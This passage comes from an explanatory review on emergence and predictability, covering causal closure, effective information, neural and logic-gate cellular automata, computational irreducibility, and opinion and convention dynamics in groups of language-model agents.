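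Their simplest example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. With 10 of 40 molecules on the left, the count on the left falls by one with probability q/4 and rises by one with probability 3q/4. These probabilities don't depend on which ten molecules are on the left, so the count is closed.

Another example is the Hopfield network, a recurrent network that stores patterns in its connections. Each unit is +1 or −1, and the weight between two units is the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their values in that pattern, divided by the number of units. The input to unit j then works out as

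h_j = p_j¹·Z¹ + p_j²·Z² + …

where p_j¹ is the value of unit j in the first pattern and Z¹ measures how closely the whole network now resembles that pattern. With 1,000 units and five patterns, five resemblance scores determine the chances for every unit and therefore the chances for the next five scores. The network that Qian and Pehlevan found by gradient descent, which holds a memory along one direction, is closed for a similar reason: all the feedback passes through a few directions of the state.

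Both examples depend on which units can affect which. Rosas and colleagues also find that the energy of a set of magnets is closed if swapping any two magnets leaves the energy unchanged. That condition excludes a grid where magnets affect only their neighbours. Suppose six magnets form a ring and the energy counts the places where neighbours point in opposite directions. One magnet pointing up among five pointing down gives two such places, and so do three neighbouring magnets pointing up. Flipping one magnet can remove both places in the first case but not in the second, so the energy is not closed. NCAs also have local interactions, so a count or an average will often miss something about the arrangement that affects what happens next.

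A macrostate can also be closed without being interesting. Pure noise in one part of a system is closed, because nothing in the microstate helps predict it. If a system contains two copies of one process, each copy is a closed level. Rosas and colleagues handle both cases by comparing causal states. Noise has only one causal state, as a constant does, and the two copies have the same causal states, so they count as one computation. By the same test, the parity of the live cells in the elementary automaton called rule 150 stores one bit, because it can start either even or odd and then never changes.

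The causal reading of closure gives guarantees about interventions only if X includes everything relevant. Causal abstraction is a separate framework for testing claims about interventions directly. Rosas and colleagues say that estimating causal states in large systems remains difficult. An easier check for the gecko would be to train one model to predict its next colour from its recent colours and signals, and another that also receives the full grid. If the second model does no better, on both damaged and whole geckos, colour is closed as far as this test can show.

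### Causal emergence

Under closure, a macrostate can predict the macroscopic future as well as the microstate does. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) make the stronger claim that a macroscopic description can have more causal power than the microscopic one beneath it.

They measure causal power by effective information. Imagine setting the system to each of its states equally often and recording the next state. Effective information is the number of bits that the next state reveals about the state one chose:

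EI = H(average of all rows) − average of H(row)

Each row holds the transition probabilities from one state, and H is entropy in bits. The first term is high if the system can end up in many different states, and the second is high if its behaviour is random.

In a system with four states, suppose each of the first three moves to any of those three with probability ⅓, while the fourth always stays where it is. The average row of the transition matrix is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has an entropy of 2 bits. The first three rows each have an entropy of log₂3, or 1.58 bits, and the fourth has zero, so their average entropy is 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

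Grouping the first three states into one macrostate gives a system with two states. Each always transitions to itself, so the system's effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the grouping adds 0.19 bits of causal power.

In an eight-state example from *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), grouping states raises effective information by 0.45 bits. The gain can come close to a full bit. If 1,000 interchangeable states mix among themselves and one other state leads only to itself, the effective information is only about 0.01 bits for the microscopic description but 1 bit for the two-state version.

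A grouping can have either closure or a gain in effective information without the other. The lumpable system above, with macro-rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), is exactly closed, but grouping its states lowers effective information from 0.65 bits to 0.19. If the third of the three mixing states instead leads to the fourth state with probability 0.1 and to each of the mixing states with probability 0.3, that grouping is no longer closed, because only one of the three can leave the group. Grouping still raises effective information, from 0.73 bits to 0.89.

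### The objection about interventions

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the two levels use different probabilities. In the four-state example, the microscopic calculation sets the system to the fourth state a quarter of the time, and the macroscopic one does so half the time. He thinks each macroscopic probability should be the sum of the probabilities of the microscopic states it groups together. The macroscopic description could then gain no information, because of the data processing inequality, a theorem that summarising data cannot add information.

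We can check this by giving the four microstates the weights ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½, which match the macroscopic experiment. The average row is then also (⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½), with an entropy of 1.79 bits. The average entropy of the rows is half of 1.58, or 0.79 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the same as for the macrostate.

Defenders of causal emergence accept part of this. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) grants that total effective information is no higher at the coarse level when both levels use the actual probabilities of their states. But it reports gains under that condition for individual transitions, and for other measures of causation. *Consilience in Causation* extends the case to more than a dozen measures and finds effective information the most conservative of the measures it examines. Their agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because the paper attributes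 it to two ingredients they share: how reliably causes produce their effects and how rarely different causes produce the same effect.

The defenders also argue that being able to predict something is not the same as understanding its causes. *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives the example of a thermostat, whose reading one could in theory predict from every particle in the room without understanding much about what causes it. This is a fair point about explanation, but an explanation in terms of temperature may be better because it is shorter, even if temperature has no extra causal power.

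*Causal Geometry* (2020) makes a more practical argument by comparing a dimmer with an on/off switch. The dimmer gives finer control if its settings are precise. If they are very noisy, its middle positions become nearly useless, and the switch, which lacks them, has higher effective information. However, a person can also use only the dimmer's two end positions. If we can choose the intervention probabilities that maximize effective information at each level, the macroscopic level can never have more than the microscopic level, because every experiment on macrostates is also a weighted experiment on microstates.

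### The revised measure of causal emergence

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) calls the dependence on equal probabilities the "critical issue" with the original theory and replaces effective information with a score from 0 to 1. It still recommends equal probabilities, but says that gains no longer depend on them and occur even with observed probabilities at both levels. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, give the formula, which simplifies to

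CP = (H(E) − H(E|C)) / log₂n

where C is the state one chooses, E is the state that follows and n is the number of states. The numerator is the information from before, and equals effective information if all states have equal weight. The new step is to divide it by the most information that n states could carry. For the four-state example, this gives:

| Probabilities used | Micro, bits | Macro, bits | Micro CP | Macro CP |
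|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at each level | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Equal for macrostates, matched at the micro level | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal for microstates, matched at the macro level | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

The macroscopic score is now higher in every row, consistent with the revised theory. In the last two rows, though, both levels carry the same number of bits, so the whole gain comes from dividing by log₂4 = 2 at the microscopic level and log₂2 = 1 at the macroscopic level. In those rows, the macroscopic description scores higher only because it carries the same information with fewer states. Such compression is desirable in a description, but Jansma and Hoel argue that a macroscopic level that adds nothing beyond compression is not truly causally relevant.

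Their own contribution is to compare many levels at once. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. They credit each grouping only with the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the finer groupings that lead to it. In a system with one source state, two states that form a cycle and two states that trap the system, the grouping into source, cycle and traps earned the most credit. This method could help someone choose among macrostates even if they doubt the causal claim, but they would first need to know every transition probability.

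### Estimating emergence from data

Nobody can write out a table of transition probabilities for a trained automaton with tens of thousands of continuous numbers. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2023 survey, notes that calculating effective information requires knowing both the microscopic dynamics and the coarse-graining, and that researchers rarely know both.

Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, train networks to learn the coarse-graining and the macro-rule together. A reversible encoder turns the p numbers of a microstate into p new numbers and keeps only q of them. A second network predicts the next values of those q numbers. The decoder then fills in the discarded numbers with random values and runs the encoder backwards to predict the next microstate. Zhang and Liu train this system for different values of q and choose the q that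 gives the highest effective information per dimension. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) has the same aim.

Zhang and Liu require macrostates to predict microstates because otherwise a coarse-graining that gives every microstate the same value would score well despite carrying no information. However, a macrostate that correctly predicts the picture but ignores hidden channels would then score badly unless the picture also determined those channels. The method therefore suits a gecko near its attractors better than one that is still growing.

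A different line of work, which began with *Reconciling emergences*, uses "causal emergence" to mean that a whole predicts its future better than its parts do separately. Its practical measure is

Ψ = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + …]

where V is a macroscopic feature, V′ is its later value, the X's are the individual parts at the earlier time, and I is the information that one quantity gives about another. A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence in this sense, but a negative one does not rule it out.

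*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) explains why Ψ often fails in large systems. Suppose ten cells each hold a copy of the same bit, and a second bit is spread across all ten so that no single cell reveals anything about it. If the feature V consists of both bits and persists over time, it provides 2 bits of information about its own future. Each cell separately provides 1 bit, the copied one, so the formula subtracts that same bit ten times and gives Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8. The paper's first proposed correction adds back the information common to all the parts, multiplied by one less than the number of parts. The result is −8 + 9 = 1, which correctly counts the bit that no cell holds alone.

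The corrected measures reportedly detect emergence in both simulated and real flocks. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller groups of parts, but they need more computation, and all of them require choosing among competing definitions of shared information. NCAs have many cells in similar states, so the original Ψ would be especially likely to miss emergence in them. Neither version tests closure, because both compare the whole with its parts one at a time. All the parts together might still predict the feature's future better than the feature itself does.

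## How the number of interacting components changes the difficulty

Stovold and colleagues' methods had trouble with several geckos on one grid, even though each gecko behaved as it did alone. They attribute this to the growing number of possible arrangements. They give no figures, so it is unclear how many geckos it took to cause trouble or what went wrong first. In other systems, adding components makes the whole easier to predict. The effect depends on how the components interact and on what one wants to know about them.

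### Several loops at once

A hypothetical calculation, which uses no data from the geckos, illustrates how quickly the problem could grow. Suppose each gecko keeps going round its own green–blue loop, independently of the others. One angle gives a gecko's position on its loop, so k angles give the joint state of k geckos. These joint states form a k-torus, which is an ordinary torus for two geckos and its higher-dimensional counterpart for more. The k-torus has one loop for each gecko and one two-dimensional hole, like the void inside an ordinary torus, for each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of geckos. If 20 points are enough to trace one loop, covering every combination takes 20^k points.

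| Geckos | Loops | Two-dimensional holes | Points needed | Arrangements of two colours | Possible counts of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 400 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | about 10 trillion | 1,024 | 11 |

A recording of 20,000 steps, as long as the single gecko's, could cover three geckos at this resolution, but four would need 160,000 points. With far too few points, the method cannot detect the loops at all. A loop of radius 1 is detectable only up to a distance of about 1.73, and two random states of ten geckos are typically √20, or about 4.5, apart. Even among 20,000 random states, most would have no neighbour within 1.73, so the method would find isolated points at the distances where it could have found the loops.

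The k-torus appears only if the geckos move independently. If one signal reaches them all at the same moment, they change colour together, and the joint state follows a single loop √k times as wide as one gecko's.

An analyst can also ignore which gecko is which and count only the green ones. Ten resting geckos then have 11 possible states instead of 1,024. Whether the current count is enough to predict the next one depends on how the signals are delivered. If every signal reaches all ten geckos, a count of three always becomes seven. If each signal reaches one gecko at random, the current count still determines the probability of each possible next count, as it does for gas molecules in one of two connected chambers. If the experimenter chooses a particular gecko, predicting the next count also requires knowing that gecko's colour.

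Ignoring which gecko is which simplifies the moving geckos too. It reduces the 10 trillion combinations to about 20 million and changes the shape of the space. The states of two interchangeable geckos form a Möbius strip, which has one loop and no void, and the space for any larger number also has just one loop. To benefit from this, the analyst needs a measure of distance that is zero between two states that differ only by a swap of geckos. The ordinary distance between two grids is not zero in that case, because each gecko occupies a different cell after the swap.

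If the geckos are independent, the simplest unit to analyse is a single gecko, which is larger than a cell and smaller than the grid. Ten loops analysed separately need 200 points. One could test for independence by checking whether the state of one gecko helps to predict the next state of another.

### A texture sampled in two ways

Stovold and colleagues had a related difficulty with the automaton that makes an interlaced texture. They ran it for 250 steps on a grid of 192×192 cells with 12 channels each. Counting each cell at each step as one point gives about 9 million points, far more than persistent homology can handle. So they used only 20 steps, taken after the pattern had settled, and compared a sparse sample of the whole grid with a denser sample of one small window.

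| | Full grid | 20×20 window |
|---|---|---|
| Cell states in 20 steps | 737,280 | 8,000 |
| Share analysed | 0.136% | 12.5% |
| Points analysed | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Persistent features | None that stand out | At least two loops and one void |

The paper treats the window's loops and void as evidence for a torus, and concludes that the method reveals the torus only when the sample covers a decent share of the data. But the samples from the window and the full grid both contain about 1,000 points, and persistent homology depends on how densely the points cover the shape, not on the share of the data they represent. If the cells of the full grid lay on the same torus as those in the window, 1,000 random points from either should show it about equally well.

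Stovold and colleagues assume that any large enough piece of such a regular image would show the same shape. This would be true of a texture that repeats exactly in two directions, because a cell's state would depend only on its position within the repeating unit. Two angles can describe that position, which would also explain why the shape is a torus. But if the repeats differ slightly across the grid, each region may have its own slightly shifted torus, and combining them could blur the loops and fill the void. The window might then show the structure of one region rather than the whole texture.

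Analysing many windows would help settle this. If each window shows a torus but two combined windows do not, the regions differ. If all the windows share one torus, the failure on the full grid needs another explanation, such as a few unusual cells at defects in the pattern.

Two loops and a void don't prove that the shape is a torus either. A Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside, has the same counts when they are calculated modulo 2, the default in standard software. Calculating them modulo 3 would distinguish the two shapes, since the Klein bottle's counts would then be one loop and no void.

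The same approach failed on the less regular Haeckel model. Stovold and colleagues say the model had the same problems as the texture, but worse, and they report no shape for it. These two cases suggest that variety among the cells is a bigger obstacle than their number, since random sampling can reduce 9 million points to 1,000 but cannot make the cells more alike.

### Why large numbers can make prediction easier

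In 1948, the mathematician Warren Weaver described how a problem can become harder and then easier as it grows. His article, reproduced on the website The Integrity Papers, uses the example of a billiard table. Nineteenth-century mechanics could predict the motion of one ball. Predicting two or three was surprisingly harder, and predicting ten or more takes an impractical amount of work. With millions of balls, nobody can follow any single one, but probability theory can predict averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of the rail each second.

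Weaver called this disorganised complexity. Many other problems involve organised complexity, which Weaver and Wirth's *Science and complexity* describes as a moderate number of variables whose relationships neither statistics nor a simple formula can fully capture. *Warren Weaver's "science and complexity" revisited* quotes Weaver's view that for these problems "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages".

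Independent geckos are a case of disorganised complexity. If each of N geckos is green half the time, the share of green ones typically differs from 50% by 50/√N percentage points, which is about 16 points for ten geckos and 0.5 points for 10,000. The number of possible arrangements grows enormously with N, but nearly all of them have almost the same share of green. The share therefore becomes easier to predict as N grows, even though it becomes harder to predict which geckos are green.

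The cells within one gecko are a case of organised complexity. There are hundreds of them, but averaging their colours loses the positions of the legs and the rest of the body shape that the automaton learned to produce.

### Groups of language-model agents that follow the majority

In a group of agents that run on language models, a trained network determines how each agent responds, but its training did not score the group's behaviour. A global training target, which may explain the gecko's simple behaviour, therefore cannot explain simple behaviour in such a group. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, treats these groups as worth studying in their own right, apart from their use in simulating people.

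De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, starting from an even split. At each step, one random agent received a list of all the others with their current opinions and chose which opinion to support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps. The macrostate is

m = (N₊ − N₋)/N

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents with each opinion, and N is the size of the group. For nine of the ten models tested in groups of 50, one curve fitted the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion:

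P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The parameter β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 30 of the 50 agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, while one with β = 3 joins the majority with probability 0.77. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, going slightly against small majorities.

The same equation describes a simple model of a magnet in which every atom affects every other equally. Part of this simplicity comes from the design of the experiment. Each agent had no memory and saw a list of everyone's opinions, so it had little to respond to except the proportions. De Marzo and colleagues also kept swapping the names of the two opinions to cancel any preference for one name. When the names were "yes" and "no", the agents preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted even with swapping.

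The majority force determines what the group does:

- Below β = 1, opinions hover around an even split.
- Between 1 and ½ ln N, a majority forms, but reaching full agreement takes a time that grows exponentially with N.
- Above ½ ln N, the group soon agrees completely.

A short calculation explains the upper threshold. When almost everyone agrees, an agent dissents with probability about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N.

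For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that β drops below the upper threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on six models, some of them newer. The force, β, stayed at its maximum for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 and at about 1.9 for DeepSeek, whatever the group size. It fell as groups grew for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Itkin counts a group as able to reach consensus whenever β is above 1, and so concludes that DeepSeek, for example, has no critical group size.

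This is a weaker kind of consensus than full agreement. The group settles where m = tanh(βm), which gives m = 0.95 for β = 1.9, so about 97% of a large group would hold one opinion and 3% the other. By the stricter threshold, DeepSeek agents would quickly reach full agreement only in groups of up to about 45. The different definitions also make the critical sizes hard to compare. Itkin puts the critical size for GPT-4o at about 900, more than ten times the earlier estimate.

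Itkin attributes the weakening of the majority force in larger groups to the difficulty of judging a small majority from a long list. When the prompt also stated how many agents held each opinion, GPT-4o's majority force no longer fell with group size. But GPT-4o also did equally well at every size when it only had to say which opinion was more common. If that test used the same long lists, GPT-4o can judge them well enough but does not use this ability when choosing an opinion. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. The group's behaviour therefore has a short description, even though it remains uncertain why its most important parameter, the majority force, weakens.

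### Conventions that spread through pairs

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments in which two random agents at a time each chose a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five encounters but did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agents still settled on the same name, out of ten options, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 took a similar number of rounds.

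Some names won much more often than others, even when single agents had no initial preference. With the two names Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. By an agent's third encounter, M's share had risen to 56.3% because the agents did not treat the names symmetrically. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.85. When the names in that history were swapped, the agent chose Q with probability only 0.45.

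Ashery and colleagues' conclusion that one cannot easily deduce the group's bias from isolated agents holds if one tests only an agent's first choice. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, show that a more complete test of single agents is enough to deduce it. With two names and a memory of up to five encounters, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. Flint and colleagues tabulated the model's probability of choosing each name in every state, then simulated whole groups from the table without running the language model again.

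For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation for x_k, the fraction of agents in memory state k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave state k when they have an encounter. In the second term, xᵢxⱼ is how often an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the agent in state i then moves to state k. The equation has the same number of variables whether the group has a thousand agents or a billion.

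The outcome in small groups depended heavily on chance, because an early run of matches could establish either name. Groups chose the same name more reliably as they grew, and above a certain size they always chose it if they reached agreement. Two Llama 3.1 agents were enough to make the choice predictable for one pair of words, while Qwen groups remained partly unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents for another pair.

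A large group can be predictable without reaching agreement. Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", or between "old" and "young", stopped converging above a certain size. The equation accounts for this because, for these word pairs, neither state of full agreement is a stable fixed point.

Larger groups were usually easier to predict in these experiments, but less likely to agree in the experiments with full lists. Flint and colleagues point out that the agents in the two sets of experiments have different information. An agent that remembers five encounters receives the same amount of information in a group of any size, while one that reads everyone's opinion receives a longer list in a larger group, and its response changes. Adding components is most likely to help when it leaves the behaviour of each component unchanged.

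### When averages are not enough

An average can describe even a large population of agents poorly. Itkin compared populations whose agents respond to a signal, such as the inflation rate in a simulated economy. If all N agents receive the same signal, the error in predicting their average response shrinks as 1/√N. But if each community receives its own distorted version, adding agents to the existing communities eventually stops helping, because agents in the same community make the same mistake, and only adding more communities reduces the remaining error.

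Independent errors may not cancel either. Suppose an agent's response is the square of the signal it perceives. If half the agents perceive 0.4 and half 0.6, their average response is 0.26, while the response to the average signal is 0.25. Adding more agents does not remove the difference. Itkin found this problem in responses fitted to DeepSeek's decisions. For decisions about how much to spend, which changed almost in proportion to the signal, the error should in theory stop shrinking at about 25,000 agents. For decisions about whether to work, it should stop shrinking at only about 29. The second result contradicted a prediction Itkin had registered in advance, and the explanation came afterwards. The agents in these tests were fitted formulas, so live agents might behave differently.

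Agreement can also come from the agents' own preferences, with little influence from others. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed agents on a square grid and gave each one the answers of its four nearest neighbours. The models' built-in bias had much more effect than the neighbours did. Neutral labels might give a different result, because the two possible answers were "yes" and "no", and other models strongly preferred "yes" in the earlier experiments. If every agent would have said "yes" alone, we can easily predict the group's agreement but learn nothing from it about interaction.

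Averages can also miss a few unusual agents. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on a name and added agents that always used the other one. For Llama 3 70B, one such agent in a group of 48, or 2%, was enough to overturn the weaker name. The most resistant case, with Llama 2, took 67%. A single agent barely changes the group average, but it can reverse the eventual outcome.

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tested directly whether it matters who talks to whom. They ran about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, which discussed mathematics problems or political statements over eight rounds. A network determined which agents exchanged messages, and labelled each connection as friendly or unfriendly. Their model gives the probability that agent i holds opinion +1 in the next round:

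P = σ(a·Fᵢ + b·Uᵢ + gᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions, each +1 or −1, and Uᵢ is the same sum for the unfriendly ones. The agent's own leaning on the question is gᵢ, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability. Replacing the neighbours with the average of the whole group and removing the leaning gives the curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted.

On networks not used for fitting, the model predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of 75–86%, compared with 50% for always predicting no change. A version that used the group average instead of the network scored 54–73%. The advantage shrank when both versions predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions, because errors built up. The model then scored 61–77% and the group-average version 56–68%, and on mathematics problems they were nearly equal for two of the four language models.

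The model still worked when the agents differed from each other, perhaps because it gives each agent its own leaning. In groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash, it predicted the next round with 80–82% accuracy.

The model described many groups together better than it described their members. El and colleagues sorted groups into five patterns, such as keeping the initial majority or switching to the other side. The model's predictions for the share of groups in each pattern were off by only about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics problems and 5 for political statements, even though it exaggerated how often individual agents went back and forth. It could not reliably predict which pattern a particular group would follow. Much of that uncertainty comes from the groups themselves, since four runs with the same agents, question and network often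 ended in different patterns.

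## Systems whose local rule is easier to explain than their global behaviour

The gecko's behaviour is simple because training rewarded one particular outcome. When a person writes a cellular automaton's rule by hand, as Conway did for the Game of Life, the rule is usually simpler than the behaviour it produces, and for some rules there is provably no general way to predict the result.

### Rules with no shortcut

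Rule 110 is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless all three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. The name comes from listing the results for the eight possible neighbourhoods, from 111 down to 000, as the binary number 01101110, which is 110 in decimal.

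A cellular automaton's rule explains its local mechanism completely but may give little help in predicting the row a million steps later. Some rules do have a shortcut. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. After 2^k steps, its state depends in the same way on just three starting cells, itself and the two that are 2^k places away, so finding its state 1,048,576 (2^20) steps ahead requires looking at only three cells.

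Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so learning its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of work. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) reports that he conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata with complex behaviour are irreducible. A longer paper by the same authors, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, calls his definition of irreducibility somewhat loose, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. It relies instead on undecidability, which means that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer a given kind of question about the system's future.

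Rule 110 and the Game of Life are undecidable because they are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation from a suitable starting pattern. In Life, one can build a pattern that runs any given computer program and clears the grid if the program stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given pattern will eventually die out could therefore tell whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) recounts that Conway and his colleagues had little success in working out how given patterns would behave, and that the proof of undecidability came later.

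The proof concerns all possible patterns on an infinite grid. Many individual patterns, such as the block and the blinker, are easy to predict. On a finite grid, every run eventually repeats, so the question can always be answered, although even an 8×8 grid has 2^64 states. A trained NCA's rule could also be universal, but the lizard it grows would still be easy to predict, because training makes the outcome reliable from one particular seed.

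### Simpler rules at a larger scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a complicated automaton might follow a simpler rule when viewed more coarsely. They grouped every N neighbouring cells into a block, ran the automaton N steps at a time, and replaced each block with a symbol. This works if the symbols of a block and its two neighbours always determine the block's next symbol, a condition called exact closure.

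One example is rule 146, a cellular automaton whose behaviour looks random. A cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. The cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a block labelled 1 if all its cells are 1, and 0 otherwise.

We can find the rule for blocks by working out how three 1s in a row arise. Their values depend on five cells at the previous step, which form three overlapping neighbourhoods. If the first neighbourhood is 100, the second must be 001, so the third begins with 01, and no neighbourhood beginning with 01 produces a 1. If the first is 001, the second begins with 01 and so produces a 0. The first must therefore be 111, which forces all five cells to be 1. So three 1s in a row require five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier.

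After three steps, a block is solid exactly when it and both its neighbours were solid at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if its neighbourhood is 111. Rule 128 is easy to predict because every run of 1s loses one cell from each end at each step. A run of ten solid blocks disappears after five steps of rule 128, or 15 steps of rule 146.

The description is exact but leaves out most of what happens. In a random starting row, one block in eight is solid, compared with one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. Rule 146 keeps producing random-looking patterns, but all we can predict about them from rule 128 is that they contain almost no solid blocks. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

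For rule 110, which is universal, the simplest coarse-graining is even less informative. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. If we label each five-cell block 1 when it is 01010 and 0 otherwise, every label is 0 after the first update. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this predictable behaviour trivial. A later summary in *Prediction* (2010) overstates this result by describing the coarse-grained rule 110 as "relatively simple and predictable".

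They also found coarse-grainings of rule 110 that keep much more information, but these are hardly simpler than the original. With blocks of 11 cells, they eliminated 463 of the 2,048 possible block states, so describing a block takes about 10.6 bits instead of 11.

Israeli and Goldenfeld explain this trade-off by distinguishing two ways that merging block states can lose information. If the merged states always lead to the same future, the difference between them was redundant, and the coarse rule is as complex as the original. The coarse rule can belong to a simpler class only if some merged states lead to different futures, and the coarse description omits those differences.

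An irreducible system can still have a useful, predictable macrostate. In an artificial example, each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone interested only in the digits can predict them easily. The letters and digits never interact, so the example proves only that such macrostates are possible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They could not tell whether their search failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power or for a deeper reason. They later argued that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, because large-scale rules have short descriptions. As the example of 01010 shows, such a coarse-graining may preserve almost nothing of interest.

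### Learned rules made of logic gates

If the weights of an NCA are hard to read, one could train it to use components that are easy to read. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neural network with a circuit of logic gates. Each cell holds a list of bits, and every cell runs the same circuit on its own bits and its neighbours' bits.

The wiring is fixed, and training chooses what each gate does. A gate with two inputs can compute any of 16 functions, such as AND, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, or XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one is. Gradients require quantities that change smoothly, so during training the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes a·b, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each gate has a probability for each of the 16 functions and outputs the average of their results, weighted by those probabilities.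 With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72 and XOR gives 0.26, so a gate that gives each a probability of one half outputs 0.49. Training adjusts the probabilities to reduce the loss. Afterwards, each gate keeps only its most probable function, and the automaton runs entirely on 0s and 1s.

| Task | Grid | Steps | Bits per cell | Gates in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | All 512 neighbourhoods | 1 | 1 | 336 of 3,199 |
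| Checkerboard | 16×16 | 20 | 8 | 22, or 5 after pruning |
| Coloured stripes | 14×14 | 30 | 64 | 465 |
| Lizard outline | 20×20 | 12 | 128 | 577 |

These counts exclude gates that pass on one of their inputs unchanged. For Life, the loss compared the circuit's output with the correct next state in all 512 cases. The circuit gets every case right, so it has learned the rule, but it is a poor explanation of a rule that fits in a sentence. One can build Life by hand from 26 gates, counted the same way: 17 to count the live neighbours, 7 to check whether the count is two or three, and 2 to combine the result with the cell's own state. The learned circuit uses about 13 times as many, and we understand it mainly because we already know what it computes.

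The checkerboard is a better case for readable circuits. The cells start with random bits, and the loss depends on only one of each cell's eight bits after the last step. Training produced a circuit that used 22 gates, and removing those with no connection to the output left five. That is simpler than we might expect from the argument that a global training target leaves the local mechanism complicated. The same circuit also made a checkerboard on a grid four times as large when run for four times as many steps.

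Five gates are few enough to trace by hand, but tracing them does not explain why the squares line up across the whole grid. Miotti and colleagues observed that the pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, though nothing in the design favours that direction. Perhaps the fixed boundary determines the first squares, and each cell then computes its value from those below it and to its left. That would explain why the circuit works at other sizes and why a larger grid needs more steps. Changing the boundary values and seeing whether the squares move would test this.

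The lizard's circuit is much harder to use as an explanation. The target picture has 400 black-or-white cells, so recording it takes 400 bits. Recording the function of each of the 577 gates takes more than 2,000 bits, even without the wiring, so the circuit is a longer description of the lizard than the picture itself. Each gate is easy to understand, but nobody has yet explained how the gates together place the head or the tail.

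Miotti and colleagues suggest that circuits naturally grow to match the complexity of their patterns. Three patterns are little evidence for this, especially since the lizard and stripes also had larger networks and more bits per cell than the checkerboard. They mention pruning only for the checkerboard, where it removed 17 of the 22 gates, so the gate counts for the other two may be well above what those patterns require. They also report that training becomes unstable on larger and more complex tasks.

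### Neural cellular automata trained on a known local law

If a loss on the final picture leaves the local rule undetermined, a loss on the changes from one state to the next should determine more of it. Richardson and colleagues provide a test, because they trained NCAs on a system whose local law they knew. The Gray–Scott equations describe two chemicals with concentrations A and B:

∂A/∂t = D_A∇²A − AB² + α(1 − A)

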